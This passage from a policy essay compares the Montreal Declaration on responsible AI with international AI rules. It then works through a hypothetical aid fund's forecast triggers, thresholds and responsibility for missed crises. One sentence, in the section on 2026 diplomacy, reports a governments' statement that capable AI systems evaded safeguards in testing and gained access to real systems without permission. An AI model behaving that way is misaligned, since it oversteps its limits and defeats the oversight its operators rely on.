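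A milder version of the objection applies to the Open Dialogue. Participants could call a recommendation irrelevant or rewrite it, but each scenario began with AI already in use, much as the 2018 workshops in Quebec were based on the assumption that it would be rolled out. The organisers also list legitimising international rules among the benefits of deliberation, which is the effect critics fear.

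A process deserves to be considered legitimate if it could have changed the outcome. UNESCO's text changed a great deal, so the claim that the results were predetermined seems too strong if it refers to the wording. The claim is much more convincing as a criticism of the agenda, since no workshop could decide which subjects UNESCO would address or whether it should write a recommendation at all.

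A better design would make it possible to see whether participants had any influence. Suppose an international agency is considering an AI forecast to divide food aid among several countries. It could commit itself publicly to four things:

- It holds the deliberation before it signs a contract, and participants may recommend a simpler method or no system.
- An independent organiser runs a lottery in the affected regions and reserves places for people whom official records tend to miss.
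- Participants can add questions to the agenda and publish a minority report.
- The agency answers every proposal in writing within 60 days, with reasons for each refusal, and only then decides.

The agency should also state at the start which choices are still open. If it has already bought the system and decided who will receive food, it should call the meeting an information session.

For Indigenous peoples, a place in a lottery may not be enough. A United Nations article (2026) calls for recognition of their "meaningful authority" over how others develop and use AI systems that draw on their data, languages and knowledge. It cites a Mila project on Indigenous voice technology led by members of First Nations communities. Mila also helped run the Open Dialogue, where Indigenous participants could only comment on a text others had written. If Indigenous peoples had that authority, an agency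 that wanted to train a model on a community's knowledge would need the community's agreement, even after a well-run discussion.

Emergencies are a weaker excuse for skipping deliberation than they appear, because Clause 5.6 concerns a system's aims and limits rather than its individual forecasts. People can discuss those aims and limits months before a flood or a famine.

Public deliberation is harder to organise during a war. The facilitators' guide for the Open Dialogue recommended recording each session and taking a screenshot of all the participants, if everyone consented. In Sudan, such a picture could endanger participants even if they had consented. An agency would have to meet people in small groups, keep no images and leave their names out of the report, which would make it harder for outsiders to check who had taken part.

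## International rules that contain similar duties

The Montreal Declaration is not legally binding, so an agency that ignored the people it had consulted would not break any law. The Declaration's principles can limit an international decision only where a state or an organisation has accepted a similar duty in another text. The closest texts are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, the UN system's principles for its own use of AI, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Only the treaty creates legal obligations, and it is not yet in force.

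| Text | Who it covers | Does it bind? | Closest to well-being | Closest to human responsibility | Closest to public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states, with guidance for companies and others | No | AI should improve people's quality of life | A person or legal entity should always be answerable | People should know when AI informed a decision |
| UN system principles | UN agencies | As internal policy | AI should do no harm | People can override the system | Agencies should consult affected communities |
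| OECD principles | More than 40 governments, and those who build or use AI | No | AI should benefit people and the planet | Each actor answers according to its role | People harmed by an output should be able to challenge it |
| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify it, and the European Union | Yes, once in force | The preamble only | States must ensure accountability for harm to human rights | States must provide oversight and seek public discussion |

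### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks member states to apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's constitution still requires each member state to put a recommendation before its own authorities within a year and report on what it has done. A government can therefore reject the text but is supposed to consider it first. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

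UNESCO's Recommendation avoids several problems in the Montreal Declaration's wording. It clearly covers decision support, unlike the Declaration's clauses on explanation and disclosure, because UNESCO wants people to know even when AI has only informed a decision. It also calls for more transparency about systems with "extra-territorial impact". A German ministry that followed this passage would tell people in Sudan that a conflict forecast had influenced its decision on aid. If the decision affected their rights, they should also be able to learn the reasons for it and write to an official who can correct it.

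On responsibility, clause 9.1 of the Declaration mentions only human beings, whereas UNESCO wants responsibility attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Under UNESCO's approach, an agency can therefore be responsible as well as its staff. UNESCO also has no equivalent of clause 9.5, which excuses the people behind a reliable system. It holds that someone should always be responsible for a decision based on an AI system, according to their role.

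The Recommendation also gives clearer guidance than the Declaration on conflicts between principles. Both leave most conflicts to judgement in context, but the Recommendation requires any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. For example, a health authority that wanted to trace an epidemic through private records would at least know which test to apply.

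UNESCO asks for less on well-being than the Declaration does. It says that AI systems should enhance the quality of human life, and it lets individuals and groups decide what that means, provided they respect human rights. It does not require a comparison with the best alternative, as clause 1.4 of the Declaration does. The closest requirement is that the use of AI be proportionate and not exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. If a fixed rainfall rule released relief money just as well as a complex model, this requirement would be a reason to prefer the rule. UNESCO's preamble mentions animal welfare, but its passage on quality of life covers only humans.

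Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) try to measure how far countries put the Recommendation into practice. Their *Global Index on Responsible AI* has 38 indicators of government policy, civil society's involvement and wider conditions such as the rule of law. Governments lose points for using AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Human oversight and transparency each have an indicator, but the index has none for international cooperation on development or for health and social well-being, which are two of UNESCO's policy areas. A country could therefore score well even if its AI systems harmed people abroad.

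### The UN's rules for its own agencies

UNESCO wrote its Recommendation mainly for states, so it does not directly govern an agency such as the World Food Programme. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the heads of the UN agencies endorsed that September, does directly govern such agencies. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office led the drafting and based the Principles on the Recommendation.

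One of the ten principles, on human oversight, requires that people can override an AI system and decide whether to use one at all. As a rule, agencies must not leave life-and-death decisions, or other decisions that affect fundamental rights, to AI. Another principle calls for agencies to investigate harm that their systems cause.

The principle on participation goes further than clause 5.6 by asking agencies to consult affected communities while the agencies are still defining a system's purpose. Citizenship doesn't matter, so residents of Adamawa would clearly qualify. But an agency could consult them through a survey, whereas clause 5.6 asks for deliberation.

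More specific rules have followed. In March 2025 the UN (2025) told its staff that it would soon offer them more AI tools for faster meeting summaries and "quicker preliminary analysis", while keeping personal data and classified information secure. This confirms that the UN wants its staff to use language models for work that shapes decisions. Although preliminary analysis would not be called a decision, it deserves particular care because it often determines which options a senior official sees.

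*The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (UN, 2026), a procedure for peacekeeping staff, draws on the 2022 principles and on UNESCO's Recommendation. It forbids staff from concealing activities that may conflict with UN law or a mission's mandate. At least one part of the UN has therefore turned general principles into instructions, although the procedure covers pictures, sound and video, not forecasts or briefs.

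All of these are internal rules. A manager can discipline an official who breaks one, but people outside the organisation cannot enforce them in any court.

### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Like other OECD recommendations, they have no legal force, though members regard them as a serious political commitment. In June 2019, the G20 countries, which include China, India and Russia, endorsed principles based on the OECD's.

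The OECD asks everyone involved with AI to pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, including well-being and less inequality. Like UNESCO, it does not ask whether an alternative would do better. It calls for safeguards such as human oversight, and wants each actor to be accountable according to its role, the context and the state of the art. Considering the state of the art could protect a supplier whose model failed in a way nobody yet knew how to prevent. This protection resembles clause 9.5, but the OECD's standard seems better than the Declaration's, because a system that is right 51% of the time may be far below the state of the art.

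The OECD principle on transparency includes giving people harmed by an AI system the information they need to challenge its output. This would help someone refused a bank loan. It is less useful to a family whose clinic closed after a foreign ministry read a system's forecast, because the principle does not say where the family could bring a challenge. The OECD principles also give the public no role in choosing a system's aims.

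### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join. Each party must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to ensure that someone is accountable when AI harms those rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duties apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the treaty's principles directly or choose other suitable measures.

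Its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce predictions or recommendations, so it covers conflict forecasts. The preamble mentions well-being as something AI may promote, but no article requires parties to increase it. The articles give more support to public control. Parties must provide for oversight and protect people's access to public debate, and under Article 19 they are to seek public discussion of important questions about AI. No other binding text comes as close to clause 5.6, although the words "as appropriate" let each government decide how much discussion to hold.

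The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Signing does not make a state a party. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and its *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification on 28 October. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least two of the three remaining ratifications must come from members. The treaty enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before March 2027.

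The EU's own rules make those ratifications harder to get. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the Union should join, not its 27 member states. That leaves 19 members of the Council of Europe that can ratify for themselves. Fifteen of them have signed, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina has gone further. The EU wants 27 votes in the body that will oversee the treaty. If it doesn't get them, the European Commission should propose letting the member states join as well.

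National security is the treaty's largest gap. A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Each government largely decides what its security interests are. If an aid ministry and an intelligence service used the same forecast of war in Sudan, the treaty might apply only to the ministry.

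SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the treaty's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. Her criticism is fair for the national security exception. The EU, the treaty's largest party, has decided that the Commission should take no position on national security uses when the parties meet, so the EU will not help clarify where the exception ends.

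In the EU, the treaty will apply only through the AI Act and other EU law. The AI Act also excludes national security, but only for systems used exclusively for that purpose, so a model that an aid ministry shares with an intelligence service would still be covered. But the Act's strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and border control, and forecasting wars abroad is not on the list.

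The treaty creates no court and relies on reports and meetings between governments for supervision. It does not bind the UN or its agencies, which are not parties.

### Why international organisations are hard to hold responsible

International law recognises that an organisation can be responsible for its own wrongs. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN General Assembly, completed 67 articles on the subject in 2011. The General Assembly took note of them but has not turned them into a treaty. Courts may use the articles as evidence of customary law, but many of the articles are based on little practice.

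Suppose a UN agency stops food deliveries to a region because a language model misread a field report, and people die. Under the articles, the agency is responsible only if the act was its own and breached one of its international obligations.

The first condition is easy to meet. An organisation acts through its officials and agents, so a decision by the head of the food programme is the agency's act, and the agency could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model. The articles' definition of an agent includes a company that carries out one of the agency's functions, so it might cover a supplier that ran the system for the agency.

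The second condition is much harder to meet. The agency probably has no treaty obligation to feed that region, and UN agencies are not parties to the main human rights treaties. Lawyers could argue that customary law protects the right to life and binds the agency, but they would have to show that a careless reading of a report violated that right, because harm alone is not enough under the articles.

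Even a clear breach would do little for the families. The articles set out how states and other organisations can make claims, but leave any rights of individuals to other rules. The families' government could complain on their behalf, though it might have caused their hunger. The agency's member states are not responsible merely because they belong to it.

National courts are usually closed as well, because a 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it. This stops governments from using their own courts to punish the UN for criticising them or feeding their opponents, but it also blocks well-founded claims. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider compensation claims from some 5,000 victims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The Secretary-General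 apologised that December and proposed a $400 million programme, but states gave only a small part of the money. An AI system is unlikely to leave clearer evidence of harm than the cholera did, so families harmed by a bad forecast could expect no better treatment.

Suing a state is sometimes possible. Relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica in 1995 could not sue the UN in Dutch courts, but they could sue the Netherlands, whose soldiers had served there as peacekeepers. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the damage suffered by the relatives of about 350 men, because it found that the soldiers had deprived those men of a small chance of survival. A government that supplied an agency with a dangerously bad model could conceivably face a similar claim, but the claimants would need to prove that the government had enough control over what happened.

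The same 1946 treaty requires the UN to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but the UN's internal tribunals hear only cases from staff. The World Bank went further in 1993 by creating an Inspection Panel that takes complaints from people harmed by Bank projects. The panel checks whether the Bank followed its own policies, but it cannot order compensation.

A better model for AI may be the ombudsperson who reviews the UN's sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Anyone on the list can ask for removal, and the ombudsperson gathers information and makes a recommendation. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list unless the states on the sanctions committee agree unanimously to refuse or refer the case to the Security Council. An agency could give a similar power to a reviewer of AI-assisted decisions. The reviewer would need to see the forecast,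 the brief and the official's reasons, and to accept complaints from people who had never dealt with the agency. The agency's governing body could create this role by its own decision, without a treaty.

### Human control of lethal and nuclear decisions

Clause 9.3 of the Montreal Declaration requires that humans always make the decision to kill, and forbids them to transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. States have come closer to accepting the second requirement than the first. In 2019, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and a commander could be responsible for an attack even if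 software chose the target.

| Statement | What it requires | Compared with clause 9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention's guiding principles, 2019 | People stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. | Covers responsibility, but not who makes each decision |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | "As a rule", AI should not take life-and-death decisions. | Similar, but allows exceptions |
| China's proposal on autonomous weapons, 2022 | States should ban lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop and that share several other features. | Much narrower |
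| American military directive, 2023 | Commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. | Weaker, since a system may select targets by itself |
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | People control all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. | Stronger for nuclear weapons, since it includes the information behind the decision |
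| American and Chinese statement, 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons. | Similar for nuclear weapons |

Campaigners count more than 120 states that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, India and Israel have generally argued that existing law is enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later, the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

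No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Detailed discussions have taken place under the weapons convention, whose parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others accept. The parties gave their expert group until the convention's 2026 review conference to work out the elements of an agreement. A majority of states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines, though the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out at first.

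Agreement on nuclear weapons is wider but covers less than it seems to. Russia joined neither of the nuclear statements in the table, and neither is a treaty. The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow an AI system to analyse radar data and generate a warning to a president that missiles were coming. The president might then have a few minutes to decide. A human would make the decision, as clause 9.3 requires, but it would hardly be the free and informed decision that clause 9.2 requires. The American, British and French wording deals with this better because it extends human control to the information a leader receives.

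### The diplomacy of 2026

Three diplomatic efforts in 2026 dealt with AI more broadly, though none of them created a legal duty.

The UN set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN, the panel assesses research and reports each year to the Dialogue, which meets in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel had met for the first time by early March (UN, 2026). States do not have to accept its findings or respond to them. The panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian AI, so they can't address decisions to kill. For other international decisions, their most useful contribution might be a shared account of how often AI forecasts and summaries go wrong, which a small agency could not produce alone.

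Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 15 other countries issued a joint statement at the General Assembly on 22 September, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026). They warned that capable AI systems had recently evaded safeguards in testing and gained access to real systems without permission. They said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The countries asked states only to explore the idea, so a signatory could comply by attending a meeting.

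President Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. This is a serious obstacle because several of the leading AI companies are American. An institution without the United States could still set standards for what its members buy, but it would struggle to inspect a model in California. The previous US administration had signed the Council of Europe's treaty only two years earlier, but ratification now looks very unlikely while Trump is in office.

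Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments and Google did not sign.

The strength of each promise depends on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to set up ways of shutting down models within their control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. These promises are fairly definite, and an outsider could check whether the repository exists. The promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, because developers owe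 that support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, and they set no deadline. The text concerns serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and warning signs of serious harm, so it probably would not have covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia. Clause 5.4 of the Montreal Declaration is wider and covers any unexpected or undesirable effect.

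In one sentence, policymakers recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If governments passed such laws, a family in Sudan harmed by a foreign decision might eventually know whom to sue. But the sentence does not commit them to any particular law, and closing one clinic would hardly count as large-scale damage. The Paris text gives whistleblowers a confidential channel and gives the wider public information, but it gives the public no say in what AI systems are for.

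The September statement and the Paris text concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A specialised model that forecasts deaths or river levels is not a frontier model, even if many lives depend on it. The two documents could still matter to an agency that used a frontier model to write its briefs, because published evaluations would help the agency choose a model.

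### How far the Montreal Declaration influenced these texts

Documenting influence requires a record such as a citation, a drafting history or testimony from someone involved. The best record is of workshops that members of the Montreal team ran on UNESCO's draft in 2020, which the organisers say contributed to the next version. This shows that the team contributed, working with hundreds of participants, but not that the Declaration's text did. The preamble to UNESCO's text names more than 20 treaties, declarations and resolutions, but not the Montreal Declaration.

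The links after UNESCO's Recommendation are clearer. The UN system's principles are based on the Recommendation, and the 2026 peacekeeping procedure draws on both. If the workshops did change UNESCO's text, they may also have influenced the instructions given to UN peacekeepers, but each step makes it harder to identify what came from Montreal.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence, because AI guidelines share much of their vocabulary and drafters who start from human rights law will often arrive at the same words independently. A shared rare phrase is stronger evidence. The Declaration's diversity principle forbids AI to restrict "the scope of lifestyle choices or personal experiences", and UNESCO's Recommendation protects "the scope of lifestyle choices, beliefs, opinions, expressions or personal experiences". This match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so UNESCO's drafters probably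 drew on the Declaration or something based on it. But the phrase concerns diversity, and UNESCO's passages on well-being, responsibility and participation don't match the Declaration as closely.

The other texts offer less evidence of the Montreal Declaration's influence. The OECD adopted its principles five months after the Declaration appeared, so influence was possible, but both documents' concern with well-being and accountability is too common to show it. Neither the preamble to the Council of Europe's treaty nor the Paris Declaration mentions the Montreal Declaration. The preamble cites human rights instruments and, in general terms, the work of other international organisations, while the Paris Declaration names several earlier initiatives by governments and companies.

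Some of the people who worked on the Declaration have become more influential than the document. Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in the same week as the 20-country statement. He is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and the Council would probably have invited him even if he had never worked on the Declaration.

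## A worked assessment of a forecast that triggers emergency aid

An agency that adopts the Montreal Declaration has to apply the principles of well-being, responsibility and democratic participation to a single AI system at the same time. This example uses an invented relief fund to keep the numbers simple.

Suppose the fund covers 200 districts in several countries. In the next three months, 10 of these districts will suffer a displacement crisis, in which thousands of people flee their homes. The fund can pay a district $1 million before a crisis begins. An AI forecast gives each district a probability of crisis, and the fund pays every district whose probability is above a set level. Alternatively, the fund could rely on its human analysts alone.

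| | AI forecast | Analysts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Crises missed | 3 | 5 |
| False alarms | 19 of 190 | 8 of 190 |
| Alerts that are right | 7 of 26 (27%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Districts judged correctly | 178 of 200 (89%) | 187 of 200 (93.5%) |
| Money paid early | $26 million | $13 million |

The forecast catches two more crises, but the analysts are right more often and spend half as much. We assume these figures are averages over many seasons, because a single season would be weak evidence. If each method had a 60% chance of catching any given crisis, independently of the other, the forecast would catch at least two more than the analysts in about a quarter of seasons by chance.

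Let M be the harm of missing a crisis and F the harm of a false alarm. M covers only the harm that early aid would have prevented, since the fund would still send help later. The forecast does less harm than the analysts if:

3M + 19F < 5M + 8F

11F < 2M

M > 5.5F

The forecast is therefore better only if a missed crisis is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Clause 1.4 requires a comparison with the best alternative, and the fund has at least two besides the analysts. It could wait until people flee, which counts as missing all 10 crises, or pay all 200 districts early and cause 190 false alarms. Waiting is best if a missed crisis is less than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Relying on the analysts is best if it is between 1.6 and 5.5 times as bad, using the forecast is best between 5.5 and 57, and paying every district is best above 57.

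### How the invented figures compare with a real trigger

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, uses machine learning to predict displacement. In *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, Kjærum and Madsen tested the Council's model on 45 provinces of Burkina Faso at seven past dates, training it each time only on earlier data. They counted a forecast as an alert if it predicted that more than 1,200 additional people would be displaced.

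| | Real model in Burkina Faso | Invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the event happened | 155 of 315 (49%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Events caught | 102 of 155 (66%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| False alarms among the other cases | 44 of 160 (28%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |
| Alerts that were right | 102 of 146 (70%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |

The real model's alerts were right much more often than the invented forecast's, mainly because the event it predicted was so common. It caught a similar share of events, but raised false alarms almost three times as often in places where nothing happened. With the real model's rates, the invented fund would catch six or seven crises and raise about 52 false alarms, so only 11% of its alerts would be right. The forecast would then beat the analysts only if a missed crisis were at least about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

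This check is rough, because a model's error rates would change if it predicted rarer and larger events. When Kjærum and Madsen raised the threshold to 10,000 people, the model's forecasts would have triggered action in 12% of cases, and the decision whether to act would have been right 90% of the time. Much of that score may come from correctly predicting that nothing would happen in quiet provinces. The model's average error was 15% overall but 34% in the quarter of cases with the largest relative increases in displacement. According to Henningsen's *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (2025), such forecasts are difficult partly because it is often unclear which events will make large numbers of people leave, even when a model predicts the conflict itself well.

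Kjærum and Madsen compared another of the council's models with 123 national aid plans, but they did not compare this model with analysts province by province. The planners' displacement figures were wrong by 23% on average and the other model's by 19%. That modest advantage makes the invented forecast's lead over the analysts at least plausible.

### Why the 5.5 ratio is a value judgement

Evidence about early aid can inform the choice of ratio. WFP's *Saving lives, time and money* (2025), written with FAO and OCHA, cites estimates that a dollar of early aid produced up to $7 in avoided losses and other benefits across ten countries. Other estimates in the report are that providing animal feed early in Kenya produced $3.50 in benefits per dollar, and that in a drought in southern Africa, a dollar of early aid did as much good as $1.30 provided later.

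On these estimates, paying $1 million early to a district that needs it brings a net gain of $6 million, $2.5 million or $0.3 million. If a false alarm wastes the whole $1 million, the ratios of gain to loss are 6, 2.5 and 0.3, and only the highest exceeds the required 5.5. But residents of a district without a crisis may still be poor and benefit from the money. If they gain half its value, the loss halves and the ratios double to 12, 5 and 0.6, so still only the highest exceeds 5.5. The estimates come from agencies that run early-aid programmes, and they concern droughts and other natural hazards more than flight from war.

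These sums also leave out most of what people care about. A missed crisis may mean a child dies on the road. Kjærum and Madsen warn that a false alarm can do harm too, because people who hear that they may have to flee might sell their belongings or leave home unnecessarily. For *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners of early aid and disaster finance and interviewed six. They argue that an insurer can average its gains and losses over many events, but a community cannot offset lives lost in one disaster against good results in another, and that no single balance between acting early and being sure is "optimal" for every situation.

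Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to prefer the forecast or the analysts, and better data would not settle their disagreement. Someone who considers a missed crisis four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the analysts, while someone who considers it ten times as bad should prefer the forecast.

The fund's payment threshold contains the same judgement, less visibly. If a missed crisis is R times as bad as a false alarm, and the forecast's probabilities are accurate, the fund should pay whenever the probability of a crisis exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R). The threshold is about 15% if R is 5.5 and about 9% if R is 10. A programmer who chooses 50% because it seems neutral has treated the two errors as equally bad. The 75% threshold that Thompson and Gibbins use as an illustration treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a missed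 crisis. A high threshold is easier to defend if the fund will have another chance to act when the forecast is more certain.

### Making the judgement matter less

The fund could also reduce the disagreement by doing less after an alert. In Akobo, a town in South Sudan, the Danish Refugee Council responds to a forecast of 1,000 more displaced people only by mobilising staff, assessing needs and identifying who should receive help. It arranges talks between communities after local warning signs, such as people feeling unsafe on the edge of town. It stores relief supplies in Akobo only after more serious signs, such as abductions and increased cattle raiding.

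Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* reports that the council tried this in mid-May 2024, when the model predicted that 1,500 people would be displaced within three months. The council paid for talks to reduce tension. If fewer people than predicted then fled, the talks may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong, so it is hard to judge the forecast's accuracy. According to Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*, the council is extending the approach to seven countries in a programme that runs until December 2027.

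Suppose the invented fund copied this design. It spends $50,000 on a local assessment after each of the 26 alerts, and pays the other $950,000 only if local people confirm the danger. They confirm six of the seven real crises and six of the 19 false alarms. Compared with the analysts, the fund then catches one more crisis, makes two fewer full payments for false alarms, and spends $12.7 million instead of $13 million.

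The two-stage version does better than the analysts however a fund weighs missed crises against false alarms. Acting on the forecast alone catches one more crisis than the two-stage version, but is better only if a missed crisis is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Under clause 1.4, a fund that uses a lower ratio should therefore choose the two-stage version. The result depends on honest and well-informed local answers, and people may be tempted to confirm a danger that brings their district $950,000.

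### Who should set the ratio

The ratio is about as clear an example as one could find of the "social parameters" on which clause 5.6 wants citizens to deliberate.

People will disagree about such a forecast partly because it can harm them in different ways. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a draft for consultation, includes a grid for recording these differences. The rows are groups such as affected people, donors and the host government, and the columns are concerns such as missed crises, false alarms and manipulation. An expert marks the consequences for each group as good, worrisome or bad. In the draft's example, a missed crisis is unacceptable to affected people and a false alarm is unacceptable to a donor.

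Donors pay for false alarms but do not go hungry when the fund misses a crisis, so they may set the ratio too low. Residents of the 200 districts face both risks, because money spent on a false alarm is no longer available if their own district needs it. They are probably the best people to weigh the two errors. The company that built the forecast should explain the options but have no say in the choice.

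The fund could bring together residents chosen by lottery and ask whether they would accept 11 more payments to districts that turn out not to need them in order to help two more districts in time. This question is easier to discuss than an abstract ratio. The residents will disagree, so the fund's governing body would still have to choose a figure and give its reasons. Donors would keep control of the total budget.

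### What the fund must tell a district it refuses

Based on the forecast, the fund refuses aid to 174 districts, three of which will have a crisis. Under clause 5.2, the fund owes people in those districts the kind of justification they would expect from a human official, so telling them that the computer gave them a low score is not enough.

Suppose the forecast gives one district a 6% chance of a crisis. A reasonable refusal letter would state that figure, the 15% threshold and the main reasons, such as few reported attacks and stable food prices. It would also state any important gap in the data and the fact that about one refused district in 58 has a crisis anyway. It would name someone who can reconsider the decision within five days and has the authority and reserve funds to pay for aid. Without that authority and money, a right to complain would achieve little before people had to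 flee.

The fund should also publish the threshold, who chose it and why, the data sources, and how many crises the forecast caught, missed and wrongly predicted in past seasons. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because crises are rare and a forecast that never predicted one would still be right most of the time.

UN OCHA's *Model Report* (2022) describes a real case where such explanations were missing. It summarises expert reviews of a drought trigger in Burkina Faso. The ethics reviewer found no information on how an outsider could learn how the model worked or why it triggered aid. The plan also did not clearly explain why it left out the Est region, which was at high risk on several measures. This rainfall trigger may not count as an AI system, but a family in Est would have had the same complaint about one that did.

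Clause 5.8 may not help people in a refused district, because they are not clearly "using a service". *SAFE AI Framework*, the 2026 standards for humanitarian AI by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, extends the right to know to people whom a system materially affects, even if they never use it. The fund should follow that wider rule.

### Who is responsible for one missed crisis

Suppose 9,000 people flee the district that the forecast had given a 6% chance. An investigation finds that the data supplier's only local reporter left in February, and that the supplier then recorded "no attacks" when it should have recorded "no data". The modelling team had never tested the forecast in places with missing reports. A local clinic had warned one of the fund's analysts about armed men on the road. She passed the warning on, but the director had forbidden payments below the threshold.

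The forecast is right about 89% of districts, which meets the Montréal Declaration's 51% standard of reliability, and the fund used it as intended. Clause 9.5 as written therefore excuses everyone involved in developing or using the forecast.

A stricter reading would protect only people who took reasonable care in their own part of the work. "Reliable" would mean that tests had shown the system could detect crises in the conditions where the fund used it.

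| Who | Clause 9.5 as written | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | No blame, if supplying data counts as development | Responsible for recording missing reports as peace |
| Modelling team | No blame | Responsible for not testing the forecast with missing data |
| Analyst | No blame | Not to blame, since she passed on the warning and could not pay |
| Director | No blame | Mainly responsible, for preventing anyone from acting on the warning |
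| Governing body | No blame | Not to blame for accepting some misses, but responsible for approving the director's rule if it knew of it |

The director bears the most responsibility because he could have prevented this miss even with a faulty forecast. His rule also conflicts with clause 9.2, because it left the analyst no real decision to make. The fund still owes the 9,000 people help and an explanation, whatever blame its staff deserve.

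The other two misses may be nobody's fault. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish the risk that an unlikely event happens despite a correct probability from the risk that the probability is wrong. If 100 districts each have a true 6% chance of a crisis, about six of them will have one. Clause 9.5 is fair in those cases, as long as nobody could reasonably have improved the forecast, but much less fair when someone carelessly entered false data. An investigator can rarely tell from one missed crisis which kind of error occurred, and so has to examine the inputs and compare many past probabilities with what happened.

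Something similar happened in Malawi in 2016. The government had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. The insurer at first paid nothing because its model showed few people affected. African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated and found that the model "had performed as expected given its parameters". But the model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, and many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety that suffered badly from that season's rainfall. Correcting this led to a payout of about $8.1 million.

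The insurer announced that payout in November, seven months after Malawi declared a national emergency. Its chair called for more care in checking the data that countries provide. This put much of the responsibility on Malawi, although the insurer had been closely consulted on the model. *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report on the policy, blames major defects in the model, the data and the process. The model may not count as AI, but clause 9.5 would strongly favor the insurer, since the software did what its designers intended. On the stricter reading, the insurer and the government would share responsibility if either could reasonably have discovered the change of crop earlier.

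Thompson and Gibbins recommend settling part of this problem by contract. An outside provider of data or models would explicitly accept responsibility for the trigger, or the parties would agree in advance how to resolve a dispute if someone withdrew or manipulated the information. The hypothetical fund could require its supplier to mark missing reports and to pay for an investigation if it failed to mark them.

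### When publication conflicts with protection

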